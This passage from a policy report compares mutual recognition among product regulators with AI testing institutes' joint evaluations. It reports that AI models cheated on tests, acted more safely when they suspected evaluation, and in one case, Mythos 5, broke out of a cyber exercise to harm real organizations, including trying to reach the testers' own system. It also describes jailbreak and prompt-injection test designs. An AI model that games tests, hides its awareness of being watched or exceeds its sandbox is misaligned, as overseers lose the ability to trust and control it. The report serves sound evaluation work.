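The usual verb is "accept", which is much stronger than the WTO's "positive consideration". Read literally, the Indonesian and Argentine texts commit both countries to recognizing FDA decisions, without requiring the FDA to recognize theirs. But these joint statements are short political documents, and neither specifies whether the local regulator may still refuse a product. A regulator that wanted to keep its judgment could argue that "accepting" an FDA authorization means treating it as evidence and then making its own decision, which would be reliance.

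Reliance would still let Indonesia's regulator ask for a storage study suited to the country's hot, humid climate, but recognition might not, unless the final rules make an exception.

For vehicles, there is no American approval to recognize. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government tests some of them after they go on sale and orders recalls if necessary. In the EU and Japan, an authority approves each type of car before sale. A country that accepts US-certified cars therefore relies on the manufacturer's declaration and the threat of enforcement by American officials, whose recall orders do not apply abroad. The standards also differ. European rules require a test of how badly the front of a car would injure a pedestrian, and American rules had no such test when the EU agreed to its statement.

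Of the five texts, only the European one uses the words "mutual recognition", but it says only that the two sides "intend" to provide it. European regulators keep their existing duties until the EU changes its law.

Accepting FDA approvals can be a good idea, and many countries do it without a trade deal. A deal makes it harder to stop. In July 2026, Britain shortened the maximum age of the foreign approvals it accepts, acting on its own authority. A country that had promised acceptance in exchange for a lower tariff would also have to weigh the risk of losing that tariff, possibly just when it had begun to doubt the FDA's work.

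### EASA and the C919

The C919, a single-aisle airliner made by the Chinese state-owned manufacturer COMAC, competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. China's aviation regulator certified it in September 2022, and it began carrying passengers in May 2023. European airlines can't register it until the EU's regulator, EASA, validates the design. In this case, Europe is suspected of protecting its own industry, since Airbus would gain from a slow review.

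EASA certifies an aircraft in four stages. Its engineers first learn the design and settle the requirements, then agree with the company on how it will show compliance, then check the evidence, and finally resolve the remaining questions and issue the certificate. An agreement between the EU and China, in force since September 2020, lets each side validate the other's designs instead of certifying them from scratch.

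COMAC had hoped for European approval in 2025. That April, EASA's director, Guillermet, ruled this out and estimated that approval would take another three to six years.

EASA has ordinary reasons to review a Chinese airliner at length. It has decades of experience with the FAA's work and very little with Chinese airliners, so it has less basis for leaving parts of the review to the Chinese regulator. That regulator and the manufacturer also answer to the same government. After the 737 MAX crashes, EASA would have trouble justifying a lighter review of a Chinese airliner than of an American one.

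COMAC's supporters can reply that the C919 has carried passengers for years and that its engines, made by an American-French company, already had FAA and EASA certificates. The engine certificates are useful evidence, but the service record is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers too few flights. Twenty aircraft each making four flights a day would complete about 88,000 flights in three years. An airliner that crashed once in 300,000 flights would be far more dangerous than a modern one should be, yet it would have about a 75 percent chance of completing those 88,000 flights without a crash.

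The protectionist explanation also has a weakness. If EASA stalled the C919 without good reason, the obvious target for retaliation would be Airbus, which assembles A320s in Tianjin, sells many aircraft to Chinese airlines and needs Chinese regulators to approve its new designs. The length of the review is therefore poor evidence of motive. New objections from EASA after COMAC had met the agreed requirements would be stronger evidence.

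### Which safeguards help

Published criteria make political interference easier to see. EASA, for instance, publishes its Safety Emphasis Items, so a demand outside the list needs an explanation. In the Gulfstream case, a public list of Canada's unresolved requirements would have let either side show whether Gulfstream had met them.

Time limits have more mixed effects. WTO rules require a regulator to publish its standard processing time or give the applicant an estimate on request, which makes a long silence harder to excuse. But a hard deadline for approval would reward a company for answering slowly and repeat what happened with the 737 MAX in Canada in 2017, when deliveries were due before Boeing had answered the regulator's questions. A better deadline would require the regulator to approve, refuse, or state in writing what is still missing.

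Technical dispute procedures, such as the steps through which the FAA and EASA settle disagreements, keep arguments about subjects like fuel ice among experts, but politicians can bypass them. Trump made his complaint on social media, and within days the Canadian minister had spoken by phone with the heads of both manufacturers.

Legal independence protects a regulator best against its own government. EU law forbids EASA's director to take instructions from any government when carrying out official duties, and companies can appeal EASA's decisions to a separate board and then to the EU's courts. Transport Canada is a government department, and Canadian law gives the minister the power to issue type certificates, which officials exercise for the minister. MacKinnon may well have kept out of the Gulfstream decision, but outsiders have to rely mainly on his word. An independent agency could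 have issued the same certificates on the same dates and attracted less suspicion.

Independence protects a regulator much less from pressure by a foreign government, which can punish the country instead of the regulator. American law would have made it very hard to ground Bombardier's jets without a safety justification, but a tariff requires no safety finding. A 50 percent tariff adds $35 million to the price of a $70 million jet.

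## What the network of AI testing institutes has done together

AI testing institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, have worked as a group only since November 2024. Ten members launched a network in San Francisco that month: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety.

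After a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the group dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), and changed its mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that the UK became its coordinator. The ten members stayed the same.

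Members share methods and have tested models together, but none appears to have agreed to accept another's results in place of its own. Neither the Network's February 2026 consensus statement nor its July 2026 guidance on testing mentions this possibility. In the terms of medicines regulation, the institutes exchange information, have tried work-sharing and have begun harmonization, but have not reached reliance. Their joint exercises do provide evidence of how much a test result depends on who ran the test and how, which anyone considering reliance would want.

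| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Methods, tried out on three standard tests | Safety across languages; cybersecurity | AI agents: data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models |
| Led by | Singapore, UK, US | Japan, Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Also took part | Other members gave input | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; the US helped with the cybersecurity part | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |

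### November 2024: three laboratories and one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model that anyone can download and run, on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They knew that two of these were too easy to reveal much about a modern model, but they mainly wanted to find out how to test together.

In the pilot, the UK, US and Singapore institutes each tested the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, while the UK got 94.8 and the US 96.4 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted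 the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. Correcting these raised Singapore's score to 96.2 percent.

Singapore's original score of 89.9 percent means that the model got about one problem in ten wrong, while the corrected score means that it got one in 26 wrong. The original score did not look suspicious by itself. The institutes noticed the fault because two other laboratories had run the same test, and they could fix it because all three shared their code. An institute that had accepted Singapore's score without checking it would have badly underestimated the model.

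On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the institutes deliberately chose different instructions. The UK used basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The American score is probably closest to the best the model can do, and the British one may be closer to how it does for someone who types in a question without much thought. All three scores are valid, but a reader who saw only one could not tell whether it reflected the model's best performance or its performance in casual use.

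Only the US ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Some of that gap might come from the test setup, because the American team gave the model worked examples in English even when the question was in another language.

### February 2025: the same questions in ten languages

The next exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work when a user writes in another language. It covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, nonviolent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. For some languages, the exercise used only part of the set.

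Members translated the prompts or corrected machine translations. Singapore then ran both models in all ten languages and used a third model to assess whether each answer was acceptable. People working for the member institutes read the answers in their own languages and checked the third model's assessments.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that humans judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 percent. They did not disclose which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's analysis, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 26 percent of the time in English and 64 percent in Japanese.

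#### The automated judge

The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages they disagreed on 5 percent or less. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning.

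A disagreement rate of this size can hide a much larger error in the safety result. Japan published a full breakdown for 400 prompts. For one model, human annotators found 81 unacceptable answers and the judge caught 41. For the other, the annotators found 30 and the judge caught 11. The judge raised no false alarms for either model, so all its errors made the models look safer. Someone who received only the automated result would have put the first model's rate of unacceptable answers at 10 percent instead of 20.

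The true disagreement may have been even larger, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. The human verdicts also varied. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes one of them changed a verdict on a second reading. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the details were specific enough to act on.

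#### Translation and local law

Small translation choices changed what the test measured. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word closer to "copy", which sounds innocent and drew a different response. A Canadian annotator found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* described no wrongdoing in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. Models also answered in the wrong language. One replied to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, which makes it hard to tell which language's safeguards were being tested.

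Even so, most of the variation came from the model's answers rather than from graders or translators. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, the answers differed in substance in over 80 percent of cases.

Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing setup affected the results. These reruns were the closest the exercise came to independent replication, but the main report does not compare their scores with Singapore's.

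#### Hacking tests

In a separate strand, the UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark that France developed. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and the US and Singapore helped with the analysis. This time, members agreed on the prompts before they began. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this shortened the review, which suggests that the members had learned from the pilot.

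### July 2025: AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as email or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. The Network published its results on agents on July 17, 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part in the tests. The US did not, although the testers used an American implementation of Cybench.

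#### Data leakage and fraud

Singapore led the tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or commit fraud. Each agent was given 156 tasks in each of nine languages (the earlier ten, minus Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi). Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

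France and Kenya contributed tasks, and six members translated them and annotated the results. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives an average pass rate of about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. These rates are far below those in the February exercise, but the models and tasks were different. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

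A pass did not always mean that the agent had behaved safely. When a request was innocent, the smaller model scored better in Farsi than in English, even when an attacker had planted an instruction. The Canadian team reviewed the agents' actions and concluded that the agents were less able to follow the planted instructions in Farsi, and that many of their tools had failed. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more competent in it.

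Translation was harder than before because the tools were computer code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could break, and the model would appear to have failed.

This time the testers used two automated judges and recorded their verdicts separately from the main annotation sheet. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the judges' verdicts differed from those of human annotators in about 23 and 28 percent of cases on average. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. Both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

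#### Hacking, with one setting changed at a time

The UK led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They tested two open-weight models, labeled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, which has 79 easier challenges. All three began with the same baseline settings to make sure their systems matched. Each then varied a different setting to see which ones mattered.

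The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. Model E solved 67.5 percent of the tasks in Intercode and 10.5 percent of those in Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5 percent and 8.2 percent. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, partly because the agents found other ways to do the same thing. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), added almost no successes.

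In the report's detailed analysis, Model E got worse at high temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F was unaffected. The report's list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats that version. This looks like a simple slip, but a tester who trusted the summary would adjust the wrong model. Readers can spot the error only because the report also includes the underlying analysis.

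Results also varied by chance. Each agent tried every challenge ten times, and Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges on some attempts but not others. If two laboratories had tried each challenge only once, they could have disagreed about many of those 45 by chance alone. The uncertainty in the overall score stopped shrinking after about five attempts at each challenge.

The testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. The instructions for one challenge referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which led to four failures in ten attempts. Another challenge required an online file that the test computer could not reach, so both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. A capable agent could have worked around most of these faults, but the scores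 probably understate what these models can do.

### Who could repeat the tests

The network seems to have published no later joint exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) counts three published exercises and examines what each member did in them. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, annotated answers in February 2025 and designed fraud tasks for the July exercise, but no document shows it running a model.

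Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to an evaluation is different from being able to conduct one. This matters for any future exchange of results, because an institute that has never run the models will find it hard to check a partner's work or notice a fault like Singapore's. But the published record may understate what some members can do. An institute that didn't run models in a shared exercise may have left the job to Singapore to save effort, which is the purpose of work-sharing.

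The Network also withheld the names of the models tested in the July 2025 exercise. This spares the developers embarrassment over results that are only indicative, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026, members published eight points of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. Testers should match the test to its purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. They should also check the quality of their own work, report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty, write headline findings that a nonspecialist can follow, and consider different languages and cultures.

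Few testers would object to any of this. The five questions that the members left open are more revealing:

- Must an evaluation rest on a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm?
- What should testers with limited money and time do first?
- How much should they publish, if the details could help someone misuse a model?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, and not only the model inside it?

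Three members have since published their own answers. Canada's institute recommends openness about methods but would withhold material such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is sensible, but another institute could then repeat the most sensitive tests only if it received the questions privately.

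#### What a tester should record

The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is written for outside evaluators, including private ones. It is advice, and has no equivalent of the ICH's last step, in which each regulator puts a guideline into effect. For another tester to repeat an evaluation, the original one should keep:

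- complete logs of what the model received and produced, and of the judge's work if a model did the grading;
- the exact version of the model and the company that hosted it;
- the version of the test and an identifier for the exact code;
- the prompts, temperature and other settings, including whether safeguards were switched on;
- the settings tried and rejected, with reasons;
- the scoring rules, the number of attempts at each question, and the way the tester combined them.

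The host belongs on the list because companies can offer the same model in different forms, such as a version compressed to save money or one limited to shorter texts. Testers with perfect records still won't be able to reproduce every answer, because a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero.

Testers should also split the questions, refining their prompts on one part, typically 70 to 80 percent, and reporting the score on the rest. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the prompt until it suits the questions being scored, and the score will overstate what the model can do on new ones.

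With these records from the pilot, anyone could have found the text limit and the faulty extraction of answers by comparing Singapore's settings and logs with the American ones. Such records would also let a second institute regrade old answers without running the model again, which takes far fewer resources than a full repetition.

But the guidance covers only existing, automatically graded tests, mostly of a model's capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards and only partly applies to agents, so the main subjects of the 2025 exercises fall largely outside it. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Members plan to work on agents next.

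### Joint American and British tests of new models

The joint exercises used models that were already public. The American and British institutes have also worked together to test a model before its release, which is more like the concurrent validation of an aircraft. In November 2024 they published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before, covering its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". In December 2024 the institutes published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1.

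Complementary tests cover more ground for the same effort, but they make it harder to catch one laboratory's mistake, since that requires two laboratories to measure the same thing. The math problems in the pilot were trivial by comparison, but they were a better check on whether the institutes' numbers could be trusted.

The Network's 2026 publications describe no joint test of a new model. The American–British cooperation they mention is on methods, such as a joint paper on how to analyze test logs. The two institutes may test the same new models in parallel, but none of these documents compares their results.

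### Two views of measurement

In December 2025 DSIT, the UK's technology department, said the new focus would be on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". UK AISI argues that trust in AI and its adoption depend on a shared understanding of why these systems behave as they do.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes its participation in more national terms. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose announcement of the February consensus, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), says that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests and for "gold-standard measurement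 science".

These aims are partly compatible. If ten governments accept one way of testing, both they and an American developer gain. National interest is also unlikely to change how many math problems a model solves, but it could influence which abilities the members choose to measure and which results they publish. The consensus leaves both choices open.

Measurement is also easier to agree on than safety. Governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree that a tester should record the temperature setting, which may be why all ten members have stayed in the Network. But by focusing on measurement, the members have postponed deciding how good a result has to be, which is the question a safety regulator exists to answer.

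## What one AI institute would need before relying on another's tests

Regulators that rely on each other have six things in common besides matching test scores: agreed requirements, evidence of each other's competence, a rule for what to re-examine, access to full reports, notice of changes to the product, and a way to pass on warnings. Each regulator also has a legal decision to make, which the other's work informs. AI testing institutes have parts of the six, but most have no such decision to make.

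### Requirements and competence

The ICH's members agree on what a drug company has to show, whereas the Network's members have agreed only on how to run certain tests. The Network's *Best Practice* guidance leaves out tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do with an ordinary internet search.

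Countries also disagree about which models their rules should cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions address the same subjects in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the models they govern, 15 of them by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. A test that one government ordered may therefore not give another government the information it needs.

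The FDA watched European inspectors at work before it trusted their reports. No government appears to have assessed a foreign AI institute that way, and the joint exercises are only a partial substitute. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Canada may have preferred other work, but a partner would need different evidence that it can carry out a test.

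Laboratories in other fields prove their competence through accreditation by a national body, and these bodies accept each other's accreditations under two international arrangements, known as ILAC and IAF. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, counts membership in these arrangements as one measure of a country's capacity for mutual recognition. Membership is weak evidence of that capacity in AI, because a country's accreditation body may have joined to help laboratories that test food or steel, and may employ nobody who can judge a test of a language model.

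A partner can learn more from an institute's conduct. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A partner should count the weak containment against the institute and the public account of it in the institute's favor.

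### What to re-examine, and with what information

AI testing has no criteria like those that decide which aircraft projects get a second technical review. Companies have reason to want such criteria. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will resist supplying the same information repeatedly or waiting through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. It suggests that institutes might specialize, with one studying models' internal workings and another studying biological risks. Specializing would save effort, but it would also make an institute's mistakes harder to catch, as with the American and British tests.

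A relying institute also needs the transcripts behind a score. AISI has caught models cheating in its tests and treats its count of cases as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some. In one cyber test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing system. A partner told only that the model had failed the test would not learn about this attempt to cheat.

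Transcripts can contain hacking techniques and the developer's secrets, so institutes would need confidentiality terms like those in the US–EU agreement on drug factories. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings. The announcement's summary does not mention full reports on unreleased models, which are much more sensitive.

Someone who only reads another organization's report, even a good one, can find weak arguments but will rarely find wrong measurements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Anthropic's reasoning using only the company's internal report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not redact anything.

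The product also changes quickly. Anthropic had moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 by November 2026, four months after the British incident with the older version. Developers can change a model's standing instructions, filters or tools without renaming it. When a regulator relies on another's assessment of a tablet, WHO wants it to confirm that the product is the same. An AI developer could give both institutes a digital fingerprint of the model file, which changes if anything in the file does. But an institute that reaches the model over the internet has to take the developer's word that the fingerprint belongs to the model that is answering.

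Warnings circulate mostly because institutes and companies choose to publish them. The British institute reported its July incident on August 4. No public agreement seems to require an institute to warn its partners within a set time. In aviation, by contrast, a state of design must keep sending safety information to the countries that register its aircraft.

### Tests without a decision

The FDA reads a foreign inspection report to decide what to do about a factory, but most AI institutes cannot approve or refuse a model. The British institute, AISI, is a research organization inside a government department. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute can warn ministers and persuade a company to fix a fault.

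UK AISI reports that France's institute advises testers with little money to begin by asking what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The same questions apply to results borrowed from another institute. Nobody can say how reliable a result has to be without knowing what decision it will inform. A one-in-ten chance of error might be tolerable in a briefing note but far too high when a hospital is about to give a model control of its computers.

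#### American clearance without published rules

The United States has come closest to approving models before release, although no statute explicitly provides for it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how this happened. An executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework and ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Later in June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

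The Center is a think tank close to the Democratic Party and is harshly critical of the president. Its account of events is still useful, and "de facto licensing" is a fair description of a company waiting for the government's consent. It is unknown what would happen if a company refused to wait.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for other institutes. If the framework bars sharing, British or Japanese testers may have to wait until an American model is on sale to test it.

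A foreign government could therefore learn that Washington had cleared GPT-5.6 without learning which tests the model took or what would have counted as failing. It could recognize the clearance but not rely on it in WHO's sense, because it would have no assessment to weigh.

#### What the EU's AI Act allows

Among the Network's members, the EU has the clearest legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. If necessary, it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission does not approve models before release, so it would use a foreign test to help decide whether to intervene afterwards.

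Article 39 of the Act also lets the EU rely on foreign assessors by authorizing assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement. These bodies must meet the requirements that apply to European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. According to the preamble, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

Article 39, however, concerns notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain face-recognition systems. They do not certify general-purpose models. An agreement under Article 39 could let a laboratory in Tokyo certify a face-recognition system for the European market, but it would not make the Japanese AI institute's report on a new language model binding in Europe.

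### Proposals for international certification

The best-known plan would certify governments instead of models. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for the risks on which they can reach consensus.
2. Each state's own regulator applies the standards to its companies.
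3. The new organization audits the states and certifies those that comply.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them specialized chips.

Certification could itself require a state to adopt the import ban. No member could then leave enforcement to the others.

The model comes partly from aviation. ICAO audits how well states oversee their airlines but cannot ground anyone. The FAA checks whether a country meets ICAO's standards and can bar its airlines from the United States if it doesn't. Countries that want access to this large market therefore have a reason to meet standards that ICAO cannot enforce.

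Trager and colleagues proposed leaving contact with companies to domestic regulators, partly to protect secrets, since states with weaker AI industries might use an international inspectorate to obtain technology. They assumed that the leading AI states would soon have regulators with licensing powers or something similar. Three years later, there are few such regulators for an auditor to certify, and Washington has a framework that the public cannot read.

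Even a well-run audit of a country's oversight system can miss a fault in one product, because it is not designed to find one. The 737 MAX, for example, came from a country whose system most of the world trusted. Certifying a state would help another state decide whose reports to read, but not which findings to accept.

Trager and colleagues also describe a stricter precedent from electrical goods, where the International Electrotechnical Commission has testing bodies review one another and forbids countries to repeat tests, so that no country can make the process more burdensome or political. Such a ban would be premature for AI, because a second test is still one of the few ways to discover that the first was wrong, although the Gulfstream dispute shows why a ban is appealing.

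*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommended basing certificates on lasting governance criteria, such as developer training, and adjusting the technical criteria as the technology changes. An institute could apply this advice to a partner by checking every few years whether the partner keeps complete logs, protects secrets and can publish bad news, and by reviewing each new test method separately.

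Adan and colleagues criticize unequal sharing of work most directly. They argue that access without control can entrench dependence, and that every participant in a joint exercise should get its own access to the model, lead at least one part and be free to publish. Recognition would make the problem worse, since an institute that never has to run a test may never learn how. But their remedy would duplicate work, and a country with five testers may reasonably prefer to spend their time on something else.

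All this will be harder for rivals than for allies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concluded that cooperation is harder on evaluations than on written protocols or methods of verifying claims. Mutual recognition between American and Chinese institutes would require both cooperation on evaluations and a great deal of trust.

### How well the aviation comparison fits

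The Center for American Progress says three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in advanced AI. For most institutes, the United States is therefore the equivalent of a state of design in aviation. American testers may see a model first, and what they flag will influence what other institutes examine. EASA depended on American regulators in the same way, and nobody gave it a reason to examine MCAS.

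AI institutes are worse off in one respect, because no treaty requires the United States to tell them anything. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June export controls as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5. Unless officials made an exception, such a ban would stop a foreign institute from testing the model, possibly when its government most wanted advice.

AI institutes can also get access to foreign products more easily than aviation regulators can. EASA's pilots cannot fly a new Boeing until Boeing lends them one, but anyone can buy access to a released model. A few institutes, including the British one, also test models before release without relying on the American institute. Institutes depend most on the developer's home country for unreleased or restricted models, which are often the most dangerous.

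Secrecy also matters more for AI tests than for aircraft tests. Boeing gains little from knowing in advance how EASA will test a stall, because the aircraft still has to handle the stall safely. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability they measure. Institutes therefore keep their best questions private, and each partner that receives a copy increases the risk of a leak. Two institutes that used separate private questions would avoid this added risk and be less likely to share an error, but they would find it harder to tell why their scores differed.

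### Models that suspect a test

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested and, unlike an airliner with an inspector on board, may behave differently as a result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic looked for signals inside the model that connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found these signals in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for doing little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without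 such an estimate, another institute cannot correct the results for the model's awareness.

Transcripts may not reveal that a model has recognized a test. In British tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 percent of real tasks but in only 2 percent of tasks it suspects are tests, and it suspects 96 percent of test runs. An institute will then observe a violation rate of about 2.3 percent (0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 10). A second institute with similar-looking tests will get about the same figure, so their results will agree even though the true rate is more than four times as high. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance but do not correct an error that both institutes share.

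The British incident has already produced a dispute of this kind. The institute and Anthropic both investigated what Mythos 5 had done and agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. If they noticed the test, the newer models may only look safer, and a third institute that received the scores alone could not tell whether this was the case.

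An institute can more easily rely on another's finding that a model is dangerous than on its finding that a model is safe. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the model may have suspected a test. Similarly, a model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it, but one that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts.

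Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers now need to see inside models to detect deception. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such access, but the numbers above support its case. If only the home country's institute gets that access, other institutes will depend more on that institute and be less able to check its work.

### A report arrives from abroad

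Suppose institute A, in the developer's home country, sends institute B a confidential report on a new model. B's government wants to know within ten working days whether its ministries should use the model and whether to warn power companies about it. B has a few engineers and ordinary access to the model.

B first asks the developer to confirm that the version, tools and filters match those A tested. It then sorts A's findings:

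| What A found | What B does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved 46 of 50 hacking tasks | Accepts it after reading some transcripts | Success shows ability, unless the model cheated |
| The model failed 20 harder attacks on industrial equipment, with one attempt at each | Samples five tasks, with ten attempts at each | One attempt is a weak test of what the model cannot do |
| The model refused 98 percent of harmful requests in English, as graded by another model | Repeats the test in its own language, with human graders | Safeguards and automated graders vary by language |
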